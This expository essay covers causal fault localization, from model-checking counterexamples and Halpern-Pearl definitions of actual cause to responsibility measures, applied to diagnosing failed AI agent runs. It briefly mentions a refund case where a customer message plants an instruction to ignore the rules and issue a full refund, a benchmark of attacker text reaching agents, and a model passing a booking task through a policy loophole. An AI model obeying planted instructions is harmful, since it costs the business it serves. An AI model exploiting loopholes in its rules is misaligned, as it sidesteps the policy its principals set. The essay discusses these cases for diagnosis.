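# Causal fault localization: from counterexamples in formal verification to failures of AI agents

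## Counterexamples, faults and agent runs

Causal fault localization means working out what caused a failure in order to find which part of the system to correct. Engineers who verify hardware and software have studied this task for decades, and they have mathematical definitions of "cause" and tools that apply those definitions to the record of a failing execution. Since about 2025, researchers have faced the same task with AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a job by calling tools such as a database search or a payment system. A developer whose agent has failed usually has a full record of what happened but still does not know what to fix. The older methods seem well suited to this problem, though how well they fit depends on how closely an agent's run resembles the executions that verification engineers study.

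### Model checking

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. In the 1960s and 1970s, the only way to be certain that a program met its specification was to prove it by hand, which was too hard for large programs. Model checking, which appeared in the early 1980s, replaces the manual proof with an automatic search. *Model Checking*, the lecture Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis gave on receiving the Turing Award for the idea, describes a tool with three components: a language for writing specifications, a way of encoding the system as a state machine, and a procedure that searches the states exhaustively.

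The state machine is a finite graph. Each node is a possible state of the system, together with the facts that hold in it, and each arrow leads to a state that can come next. An execution is a path through the graph. The tool searches the graph and either proves that the specification holds on every path or outputs a counterexample, which is a path on which the specification fails.

Specifications of this kind are mostly about the order of events, so engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A standard example, which Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, also uses, is the rule that every request is eventually granted:

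$$G(\mathit{request} \rightarrow F\,\mathit{grant})$$

$G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually", so the formula requires that whenever there is a request, a grant comes at that moment or later. If we replace $F$ with $X$, which means "next", the grant must come at the next moment. If we instead replace $F\,\mathit{grant}$ with $\mathit{wait}\;U\;\mathit{grant}$, where $U$ means "until", the grant must still arrive eventually, and a waiting signal must stay on until it does.

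The choice of operator changes what a counterexample looks like. A request at moment 4 with no grant at moment 5 is enough to refute the version with $X$. No finite stretch of execution can refute the version with $F$, because the grant might still come later. The counterexample has to be a path that ends in a loop, with an unanswered request and no grant anywhere in the loop. Verification researchers call a rule that nothing bad ever happens a safety property, and a rule that something good eventually happens a liveness property.

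A positive answer also needs some care, because the request formula holds even in a system that never receives a request. Chockler cites IBM engineers who found that typically 20% of specifications passed in a similarly empty way during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that each such pass pointed to a real problem.

A system of $n$ components with $m$ states each can have $m^n$ states, so engineers simplify the model before they search it. The simplified model can contain paths that the real system could never follow. Clarke and colleagues call a counterexample of that kind spurious, and engineers check for it by comparing each counterexample with the detailed system before believing it. Developers of AI agents, by contrast, know that their failing run happened but have no graph of the other runs that could have happened instead.

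### Three questions about one failure

Clarke thought it impossible to overstate the importance of counterexamples for debugging, and remarked that some people use model checkers only to find them. But a counterexample can contain too much information to read easily. In one circuit he mentions, with 9,510 latches and 9,499 inputs, the shortest path to a bug was 37 steps long, which amounts to about 700,000 individual values, presumably nearly all unrelated to the bug. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) write that a counterexample gives us knowledge that a system violates its specification, but usually no understanding of why.

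Someone who asks "Why did it fail?" may be asking any of at least three questions, and much confusion about diagnosis comes from answering the wrong one.

- Where does the trace violate the specification?
- Which event in the run caused the violation?
- Which part of the system should somebody correct?

Chockler describes a working arrangement in which locating a violation is separate from debugging the design. A verification engineer checks a formula against a hardware design that a colleague wrote. The check fails and produces a trace. She leaves the debugging to her colleague, but wants to know which of the formula's conditions failed and at what point in the trace. She can find this out from the formula and the trace without knowing how the design works inside.

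Deciding what to correct requires distinguishing failures from faults. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues give the standard definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the bad internal state that can lead to a failure. It can lie dormant for years in code that nobody executes. Even an active fault may not lead to a failure. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* points out that the program may later mask or repair the bad state before anyone can observe it. A run without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the system has no faults. But one can trace every failure back through a bad state to a fault.

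The event that caused a failure can occur outside the part that needs correcting. Zeller (2003) writes in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*: "Just because something is a cause, it need not be an error." His example is a computer that catches a virus from an e-mail. The virus code causes the infection, but the owner of the computer cannot repair the virus. She can change the mail program that let the code run. Calling the mail program faulty requires a view about how mail programs ought to behave, which causal analysis cannot supply. I think this is why the definition of a fault includes the word "adjudged".

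Sometimes the specification itself needs correcting. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system does exactly what its specification requires but the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. A system can also violate its specification and still serve its purpose. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes how the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem through a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better result.

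### What an agent is, and what a run contains

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot carry out actions. It can only produce text that requests an action, and other software has to execute the request, return the result to the model and decide when to stop. The terms for this software vary. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that executes its requests, but notes that many people use "harness" for everything outside the model. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Finding faults doesn't require the distinction, so here "scaffold" means all the software around the model that makes it an agent. Because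 an agent is the model and the scaffold together, a failure of the agent may be due to either.

A run is a series of steps, each consisting of an action and an observation. The agent acts, usually by calling a tool, and what the tool returns is added to the model's context for choosing the next action. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) also includes the model's written reasoning and proposed response in each step's record. The outcome is the state of the world at the end of the run, rather than a sentence in the trace. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

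Parts of a specification carry over to such runs fairly easily. Anthropic sketches a test for a support agent that handles refunds. Among other things, the agent must have called an identity check, and the refund must be no larger than 100. One could write "no refund until the identity check" with the operator $U$. Other requirements are hard to write as formulas, such as the test's requirement that the agent show empathy, which a language model grades.

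Agents are harder to debug than ordinary programs for two reasons. First, the same input can produce different runs, because the model's output involves chance. Second, an agent can make a mistake and continue fluently for a long time without raising an error, whereas a conventional program often throws an exception close to the point where something broke. Huo and colleagues describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a bad decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50.

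### A wrong refund

A short invented example shows most of the difficulties. An annoyed customer asks a shop's support agent for a refund on a pair of headphones.

1. The agent looks up the order. The order system returns a price of 180 dollars and a purchase date 40 days ago.
2. The agent searches the shop's help pages for the refund policy. The search tool returns a page with a 60-day limit. The shop cut the limit to 30 days in the spring, but nobody took the old page out of the search index.
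3. The agent calls the payment tool for 180 dollars, and the tool reports success.
4. The agent writes to the customer that the money is on its way.

The specification requires the shop to pay every refund within its current limit and none outside it. The trace violates this at step 3, when the agent pays the refund. But paying was correct given the page the agent had just read. The run went wrong at step 2, when the agent searched for the policy. The search itself was sensible, but the observation it returned introduced the fault.

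The shop could delete the old page. It could also have the payment tool reject any refund outside the limit, which would catch wrong refunds with other causes too. If the page carried a date, the shop could instruct the model to check dates, or look for a model that does so unprompted. Any of these changes might have prevented this refund. Which one counts as correcting *the* fault depends on what the shop was entitled to expect from its index, its payment tool and its model.

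Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses a similar case in which the customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that issued the refund, because that step only carried out a decision made in the previous one. This is a little too strong. The payment call is a cause of the loss, since no money would have moved without it, even though the run did not go wrong there.

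Recent diagnostic systems for agents make a similar separation in their definitions. *AgentTrace* (2026) distinguishes the point where the error appears from the root cause, "the earliest decision point whose correction would prevent the error". *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) separates oddities in the trace, errors in the process and failures of the outcome, and requires every item in a diagnosis to refer to a concrete event. The *AgentTrace* definition gives a sensible answer only if we already know which decisions were incorrect. If "correction" meant any change that averts the refund, step 1 would qualify as the root cause, because an agent that had failed to find the order would have paid nothing.

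### Why the log is not enough

The log of the refund run doesn't show whether the outdated page or the customer's anger caused the refund, because both came before it. A reader will probably blame the page, and in this case that is a good guess. But the log would be the same if the model refunded angry customers whatever the policy was, and would have paid even with the current page.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make this objection to a whole style of research, in which a person or a language model reads finished runs and gives each one a label for what went wrong. Such a label, they argue, cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They note that one well-known catalogue of agent failures, MAST, lists failures to verify results among its types and also reports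 that these are frequent in successful runs. (How often models that read logs name the right step is a separate matter, though the scores so far are low.)

Their own data illustrate this. They examined a safety benchmark in which an attacker's text reaches the agent by various routes, and asked which route leads to unsafe actions. Responses from outside services carried the text in 84.9% of the runs where the attack succeeded, but also in 84.6% of the test cases that they could classify, so the first figure may reflect the makeup of the benchmark rather than the behavior of agents. After they adjusted for the type of attack and of unsafe behavior, the odds ratio between the routes was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with no difference.

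What would settle the matter of the refund is to change the page, leave the customer as angry as she was, and see what the agent does. This is an intervention, and the usual way to make the idea exact is a structural causal model: a set of variables, with an equation for each that fixes its value from the values of others. Baier and colleagues compare it to a circuit, in which some values come in from outside and the wiring determines the rest. For the refund, a first attempt might be:

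- limit = the number of days on the page that the search returns
- eligible = yes if the days since purchase are no more than the limit, otherwise no
- refund = the price if eligible, otherwise nothing

With 40 days since purchase and a limit of 60, the refund is 180 dollars. To intervene on the limit, we replace its equation with "limit = 30" and recompute the variables that depend on it. Now 40 exceeds 30, so the customer is not eligible and the refund is zero. The purchase date does not change, because it does not depend on the limit. If we instead intervene on the refund and set it to zero, the limit remains 60, because an intervention changes only the variables that depend on the one we set.

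Setting a value to 30 differs from finding past runs in which it happened to be 30, because those runs may differ in other ways. For example, the shop may have updated its help pages only for new products, and customers with new products may be calmer. An intervention sets the variable independently of whatever normally determines it, which rules out this kind of explanation for a difference in outcomes.

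The equations above leave out the customer's mood and assume that the model applies the policy it reads. For a real agent, nobody can write down the equation for "refund", because a language model determines its value. The only way to learn what the agent would do with the current page is to insert that page at step 2 and let the run continue. Because the model's output is partly random, one continuation is weak evidence. If the agent paid in 19 of 20 continuations with the old page and in 1 of 20 with the current one, we would have good reason to blame the old page. If it paid in 19 of 20 with either page, we would start to wonder whether the customer's anger led to the refund.

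Even when the equations are exact and nothing is random, asking whether the failure would have happened without some event can give the wrong answer about its cause. Suppose the index holds two copies of the old page. If we remove the copy that the search returned, the search returns the other one, and the shop still pays the refund. The test therefore wrongly implies that the page the agent read was not a cause of the refund. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl wrote their definition of actual cause to handle cases like this.

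## Deciding whether an event caused a failure

The two copies of the outdated refund page are a case of what philosophers call preemption, in which one cause brings about the outcome and so keeps a backup from doing so. In their usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters the bottle, so Billy's doesn't hit it. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's did not, even though the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw.

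To apply a formal test to this example, we need to write it as equations. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses five variables, each 1 (yes) or 0 (no). $ST$ and $BT$ record whether Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ whether their stones hit, and $BS$ whether the bottle shatters.

$$SH = ST \qquad\quad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH \qquad\quad BS = SH \vee BH$$

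The middle equation contains the preemption, since Billy's stone hits only if Suzy's does not. The context, meaning the background facts that the model takes as given, sets $ST$ and $BT$ to 1. The equations then fix everything else, and they also tell us what would have happened in other situations:

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
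| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suzy does not throw, and we force Billy's stone to miss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The but-for test asks whether the outcome would have happened without the event. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either throw alone would shatter it, then the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had held back. By this test, neither throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though it shattered because they threw rocks at it.

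### The 2005 definition

Halpern and Pearl address this by looking for the missing dependence under a contingency. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Suzy's throw. But if Suzy had not thrown, it would have depended on Billy's, so a definition has to allow enough contingencies to count Suzy's throw as a cause without also counting Billy's.

Some notation is needed. $(M,u) \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true when we solve the equations of model $M$ in context $u$. $[X \leftarrow x]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after we set $X$ to $x$ by force. $X$ can stand for several variables at once. Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and tightened it in 2005. In the 2005 version, as Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, state it, $X = x$ is a cause of $\varphi$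 if three conditions hold:

- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in the actual situation.
- AC2: We can divide the model's variables into two sets $Z$ and $W$, with $X$ in $Z$, and find values $x'$ and $w$ such that
  - (a) $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$, and
  - (b) $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x,\, W' \leftarrow w,\, Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi$ for every subset $W'$ of $W$ and every subset $Z'$ of the rest of $Z$, where $z^*$ stands for the actual values.
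- AC3: $X$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies the conditions.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both happened. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from the cause. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2(a) applies the but-for test under the contingency $W = w$. AC2(b) restricts which contingencies we can use. When we restore the suspected cause, the outcome must occur again, whether we impose all of the contingency or only part of it, and even if we return other variables to their actual values.

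For Suzy, we take the contingency that Billy does not throw. When neither child throws, the bottle survives, which satisfies (a). When we restore Suzy's throw, her stone hits and the bottle shatters whatever Billy does, which satisfies (b). For Billy, the obvious contingency is that Suzy does not throw. Part (a) holds again, but (b) fails because it also requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws, Suzy does not, and $BH$ returns to its actual value of 0. The last row of the table shows that the bottle stays intact in that case. No other way of dividing the variables makes Billy's throw a cause either.

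The 2005 version added the phrase "every subset $W'$ of $W$" to handle cases like the following. A prisoner dies if A loads a gun for B and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another gun. In fact, A loads, B does not shoot, and C does. The 2001 definition made A's loading a cause of the death because it considered a contingency in which B shoots and C does not. The 2005 version also tests what happens if only C's action is changed. B still does not shoot, so the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, and A's loading is therefore not a cause.

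### Only what actually happened

People who argue about the bottle rarely discuss what would have followed if Billy had stayed at home. They point out that his stone didn't hit it. Halpern's 2015 version builds on this observation and allows us to hold other variables only at the values they actually had. AC1 and AC3 remain as they were, and AC2 becomes much shorter. There must be a set $W$, with actual values $w^*$, and a setting $x'$ such that

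$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w^*]\,\neg\varphi$$

Part (b) is no longer needed, because restoring $X$ while everything in $W$ has its actual value gives back the actual situation, in which the outcome occurred.

To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we hold $BH$ at its actual value, 0, and cancel her throw. This gives the last row of the table, which counted against Billy's throw being a cause under the 2005 version. Billy's throw would be a cause only if holding some variable at its actual value made the bottle's shattering depend on his throw. No variable does this, because Suzy's stone hits in any case.

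The same reasoning gives the right answer about the refund. We hold "the search returns the second copy" at its actual value, "no", and remove the first copy. The agent then sees no outdated page. If it pays nothing without seeing one, the first copy caused the refund.

Changing an actual cause does not always prevent the failure. Stopping Suzy, for example, would not have saved the bottle. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest sets of changes that would have saved it. Each of the four sets combines Suzy's throw or hit with Billy's throw or hit. Likewise, the shop has to remove both copies of the page, although only one caused this refund. Someone using these definitions to find a fault therefore has to distinguish the causes of a failure from the changes that would have prevented it. A cause that shows up only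 when we hold something else fixed explains the failure, but removing that cause alone would not have prevented it.

### When either event would have been enough

In the stone example, one process cut off the other, but sometimes both processes run to completion. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match in it, and either alone would have burned it down. Philosophers call this overdetermination. With $L$ for lightning, $MD$ for the dropped match and $FF$ for the forest fire, the equation is $FF = L \vee MD$. The but-for test again finds no single cause.

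Under the 2005 version, the lightning and the dropped match are each a cause. To test the lightning, we suppose that nobody drops a match, and the fire then depends on the lightning. The 2015 version forbids this contingency because somebody did drop a match. With $MD$ held at its actual value of 1, the forest burns whether or not lightning strikes. Preventing the fire requires changing both events, so the pair is the cause and each event is only part of it.

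It may seem odd to deny that lightning caused the fire. But compare a wetter forest that burns only if both events happen, $FF = L \wedge MD$. There, each event is a but-for cause, and both versions name each one separately. The 2005 version therefore gives the same list for the dry forest and the wet one, whereas the 2015 version tells them apart. I would rather have the 2015 answer when debugging, because an engineer who sees two separate but-for causes knows that removing either would have been enough, and one who sees a pair knows that she has to deal with both. (A numerical degree of responsibility can recover some of this information under the earlier version.)

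Halpern also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions. The converse is false. For example, A's loading of B's gun is a cause under the 2001 version but not part of a cause under the 2015 version.

### How hard it is to check a cause

Checking whether an event is a cause means searching for a suitable $W$. A model with $n$ other variables offers $2^n$ choices, which for 40 variables is about a trillion. Complexity theory gives a more exact account of the difficulty, and the answer differs by version:

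| Version | Single event | Any set of events |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete; NP-complete if all variables are binary | the same, since causes are always single events |
| 2005 | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even if all variables are binary | $D_2^P$-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | $D_1^P$-complete |

A problem is in NP if we can quickly verify a "yes" answer given the right evidence. Under the 2015 version, the evidence is a set $W$ and an alternative value for the suspect, and verifying it takes one pass through the equations. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class, and no known method solves all NP-complete problems quickly. For a cause made of several events, we must also show that no smaller part is enough, which requires ruling out all possible evidence for every smaller part. $D_1^P$ is the class of problems that combine a search for evidence of one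 claim with a search that rules out all evidence for another.

Under the 2005 version, even a proposed $W$ is hard to check, because AC2(b) must hold for every subset of $W$ and of $Z$. This nests a second search inside the first and raises the complexity classes one level, to $\Sigma_2^P$ and $D_2^P$. In practice, the 2015 version reduces the main question to a form that existing solvers handle well, but the 2005 version generally does not.

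These results describe the worst case over all models, and restricting the models can reverse the order of difficulty. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studies the diagrams of AND and OR gates that safety engineers use to trace how component failures combine to produce a system failure. For fault trees, checking a cause takes polynomial time under the 2005 version but remains NP-complete under the other two.

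### Putting the question to a solver

A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, translated AC2 of the 2015 version into such a formula for models with binary variables. The formula requires all of the following at once:

- The outcome does not occur.
- The context is what it actually was.
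- Every variable in the suspected cause has the opposite of its actual value.
- Every other variable either obeys its equation or keeps its actual value.

The last requirement spares us from listing the possible sets $W$. For Billy's hit, for example, it reads

$$\bigl(BH \leftrightarrow (BT \wedge \neg SH)\bigr) \vee \neg BH$$

and the solver may satisfy whichever side it likes. If we ask about Suzy's throw, the solver returns the last row of the table, in which $BH$ has kept its actual value against its equation. Ibrahim and colleagues checked causes in models of more than 4,000 variables in under 5 seconds, while earlier search methods had managed fewer than 30 variables.

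The program's weak point was checking minimality (AC3), which sometimes required going through every solution of a formula, and there could be a great many. Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, instead looked for a solution that changes as few of the suspected variables as possible. They used either integer linear programming, which minimizes a sum subject to linear inequalities, or MaxSAT, which distinguishes clauses that the solver must satisfy from clauses that it may break for a penalty. If we suspect that both throws together caused the shattering, either method finds that one change is enough and returns Suzy's throw. When the suspected cause is too broad, these methods therefore return a smaller one instead of only answering "no".

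On 224 queries about large models, the older SAT method answered 187 and ran out of memory or exceeded two hours on the other 37. Both new methods answered all 224, and the slowest query took about 100 seconds. In extreme cases, the older method took around 113 minutes while the new ones took less than 5 seconds.

Ibrahim and Pretschner also wrote a program that infers a cause without being given a suspected one. It assigns each variable one of three roles: part of the cause (it breaks its equation and changes its value), part of the contingency (it may break its equation but keeps its value), or neither (it follows its equation). The solver makes the last group as large as possible, which yields a cause with the highest degree of responsibility. In the bottle example, the program returns Suzy's hit rather than her throw. It answered 63 of 67 queries on the large models. One model of about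 8,200 variables took 63 seconds, but a more complex one with 6,600 took 1,400 seconds, and at 7,150 variables the program ran out of memory.

The largest models in these tests were artificial trees or versions of a security model that grows with the number of employees in the company. A model of a real accident, the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, has 95 factors. At that size, writing the equations correctly is a much bigger problem than solving them.

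### Finding all the causes

The inference program returns one cause, but dividing responsibility requires the full list of causes. Until November 2026, no algorithm guaranteed a full list. Woydt and colleagues' algorithm, TrAC, guarantees one for the 2015 version.

TrAC works backward from the outcome. It first collects the combinations of values in which the outcome does not occur, and uses the equations to work out which values further upstream are compatible with them. It then takes sets of variables upstream of the outcome and tries every way of dividing each set into a suspected cause and a contingency. For each division, it checks whether any stored combination matches the context and the actual values of the contingency. If one does, the suspected cause satisfies AC2. TrAC doesn't need to try alternative values for the suspected cause, because the stored combinations already contain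 every value that works. Finally, it discards causes that contain smaller ones. For the bottle, it returns exactly two causes, Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit.

Each upstream variable can be in the cause, in the contingency or in neither, so $a$ variables can require up to $3^a$ lookups, or about 4.8 million for 14 variables. Shortcuts avoid most of these lookups, but memory is a tighter limit. On a machine with 32 GB of memory, the search finished for all 390 random test models, which had up to 15 variables, but ran out of memory with 16. Each additional binary variable doubles the number of combinations to store. All causes can therefore be listed for models about the size of a textbook example, while a single cause can be found in models several hundred times larger.

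TrAC also requires the full set of equations. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents an approximate search that gives up the guarantee and can miss causes, but runs in polynomial time and handles variables with many values and models that involve chance. The search tests alternative values by running the model forward, so it can work on a system whose equations nobody has written down. This makes it closer to what an AI agent would need.

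### The choice of variables

This computation doesn't help if the definition is wrong, and no definition is generally accepted. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes two decades in which researchers proposed definitions, found counterexamples and proposed new definitions, and notes that some authors now prefer to accept several notions of actual cause. Halpern knows of no way to show that a definition is right, and hopes only to show that his is useful. Still, a single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions, and the disputes are about cases with backups and redundancy.

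The main worry for anyone diagnosing a system is that the verdict depends on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose we leave out the variables for the two hits and write $BS = ST \vee BT$. This equation has the same form as the one for the dry forest. The 2005 version now makes both children causes, the 2015 version makes the pair a single cause, and neither singles out Suzy.

Adding variables can matter just as much. Halpern adds a variable $B$ to the dry forest model for "the match alone started the fire", with $B = \neg L \wedge MD$ and $FF = L \vee B$. A fire occurs in exactly the same circumstances in the new model as in the old one, but now only the lightning is a cause, and the arsonist's match is not part of a cause.

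At least under the earlier versions, the range of values a variable can take also matters. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. If A could have dumped only 0 or 100 kilograms, B is not a cause. If A could also have dumped 50, B is a cause, because in that contingency the fish die only if B dumps its 60 kilograms. Under the 2015 version, only A is a cause in either case.

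Halpern replies that this sensitivity is desirable. An analyst who includes a variable for how the fire started has shown an interest in the mechanism, so the verdict should reflect it. Under the earlier versions, two fault trees that fail under exactly the same combinations of component failures can also have different causes. Caltais and colleagues defend this on similar grounds, arguing that the intermediate gates represent real subsystems that somebody could intervene on.

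I find this convincing when the extra variable describes something we could have observed. A camera could have recorded which stone hit the bottle. It is less convincing for "the match alone started the fire", which only combines two facts we already had. A hardware engineer can do little to sway the verdict by adding variables, because the design determines the signals. Nobody has drawn up a similar list of variables for an agent's run.

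### Sufficient sets

The NESS test, which comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means the event belongs to a set of things that actually happened, which together were enough to bring about the outcome but would not have been enough without the event. In the dry forest, the lightning alone forms such a set, and so does the match. Each is therefore a cause, as under the 2005 version, and we don't have to imagine what would have happened without the other.

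Preemption is harder for this approach to handle, because Billy's well-aimed throw also looks sufficient. One solution is to require each link in the causal chain to be sufficient for the next. Suzy's throw was enough for her hit, and her hit was enough to shatter the bottle. Billy's throw fails this test because it could have shattered the bottle only through a hit that never happened.

The two approaches agree more often than their starting points suggest. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proved that a definition modeled on NESS matches the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet. The 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition moved away from NESS again. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) observes that this version has no clause about sufficiency, and points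 to work by Sander Beckers that adds one by combining NESS with counterfactuals. The 2015 version does imply that the outcome occurs when nothing changes, so Halpern could answer that the old clause (b) follows automatically. But this is much weaker than saying that the cause and a few other facts were enough to produce the outcome. The difference matters in debugging because an engineer wants to know both what would have prevented the failure and whether the same few conditions will cause it again.

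### What counts as normal

In another example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote, and the victim survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival. Yet the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which has the same logical form as the dry forest example. Any definition based only on the equations must therefore treat the antidote and the lightning the same way. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause, and under the 2015 version, it is part of one. Halpern concluded in 2008 that causality must depend on more than the equations.

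His repair, later developed with Christopher Hitchcock, ranks situations by how normal they are. An imagined situation then counts as evidence for a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The argument that the antidote was a cause relies on imagining coffee that contains poison but no antidote. That situation is not at least as normal as the actual one, in which ordinary coffee contains an antidote, so the bodyguard no longer counts as a cause.

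The 2015 version still needs this repair, though less often. Suppose that the assassin poisons the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The antidote now counts as a cause of the victim's survival under all three versions, because if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. Ranking by normality avoids this result, because in the story the assassin would never have poisoned the coffee without the antidote in it.

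One objection is that whoever supplies the ranking can choose it to get the desired answer. Even the verdict that Suzy's throw was a cause is open to dispute. Under the 2015 version, it depends entirely on the last row of the table, where Billy throws with perfect aim, nothing is in the way, and his stone misses. In another example, Halpern rules out a very similar situation, in which a train fails to take the left-hand track although the switch points left, because it is less normal than what happened. If the train's failure to follow the switch is too abnormal to count, it isn't obvious why the stone's miss should count. The 2005 version avoids this difficulty because the row in which neither child throws is enough to establish that Suzy's throw was a cause, and nothing in that row is abnormal.

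## Measuring how much each cause contributed

A definition of actual cause only sorts events into causes and non-causes, so an engineer with a dozen causes of one failure still has to decide which to look at first. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for ranking them, but several researchers in verification have since preferred one from game theory, which can rank the same causes in the opposite order.

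### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election with 11 voters. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11–0, the earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition make every vote a cause of the victory. They say the same about each winning vote at 6–5, although a single vote seems to matter much less in the landslide. Chockler and Halpern capture the difference by counting how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on the suspected cause:

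$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other variables whose actual values we must change to reach a contingency that satisfies AC2. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

If Mr. B wins 6–5, any one of his voters could have reversed the result alone, so $k = 0$ and each has responsibility 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one more switch would reverse the result, so $k = 5$ and each has responsibility 1/6. If he wins 1001–0, each has responsibility 1/501. People who voted for the loser have responsibility 0 for the victory.

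The same count distinguishes the two forests, which have identical causes under the 2005 definition. Lightning and the match each have responsibility 1/2 in the dry forest, where either would have been enough to start the fire, and responsibility 1 in the wet forest, where the fire needed both.

Holding a variable at its actual value does not count as a change. Suzy's throw therefore has responsibility 1 for the shattered bottle, because if we hold "Billy's stone hits" at its actual value of "no", the bottle shatters only if she throws. But Chockler and Halpern also let the analyst rule out unreasonable situations, and one where Billy throws and misses for no reason is a good candidate. If we rule it out, we have to cancel Billy's throw instead, which counts as one change and lowers Suzy's responsibility to 1/2. Her throw is a cause either way, but its degree of responsibility depends on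 which situations the analyst allows.

### Blame

To calculate the degree of responsibility, we need to know the facts and the equations. When somebody is unsure of them, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the situations the person considers possible, weighting each situation by its probability, and call the result the degree of blame.

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But as far as each man knew, he had a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullets, so each has blame 1/10.

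Blame depends on whose uncertainty we use and at what time. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame for a death the drug causes, relative to what she knew. Relative to what she should have known, her blame may be high. In another of their examples, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbor Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Once Glenn has a cold, there is a two-thirds chance that he would have caught it anyway, so Joe's blame is 1/3. If a cold costs 300 dollars, Joe's share of the damage is 100 dollars. Before anyone fell ill, the expected damage from spraying was only 30 dollars.

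Chockler sees no natural use for blame in formal verification, where engineers take the model and the specification as known. Someone diagnosing an AI agent is closer to Glenn's position, because nobody has the equations behind the language model's choices.

### Redundant grants

In verification, the degree of responsibility first proved useful for specifications that pass. A pass can mean that the specification is too weak. Engineers check for this with a coverage test, in which they flip one value in one state of the system and check the specification again. If it fails, the specification covers that value. Like other but-for tests, coverage misses a value when a backup would keep the specification true.

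Suppose the rule is that every request is eventually granted, and that three grants follow one request on a path. Removing any one grant leaves two others, so the rule still holds and none of the three is covered. But if we first remove two, removing the third breaks the rule. Each grant is therefore a cause of the pass, with $k = 2$ and responsibility 1/3. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman also include a fourth grant that has no bearing on any request. A coverage report would list all four as uncovered, but the fourth has responsibility 0.

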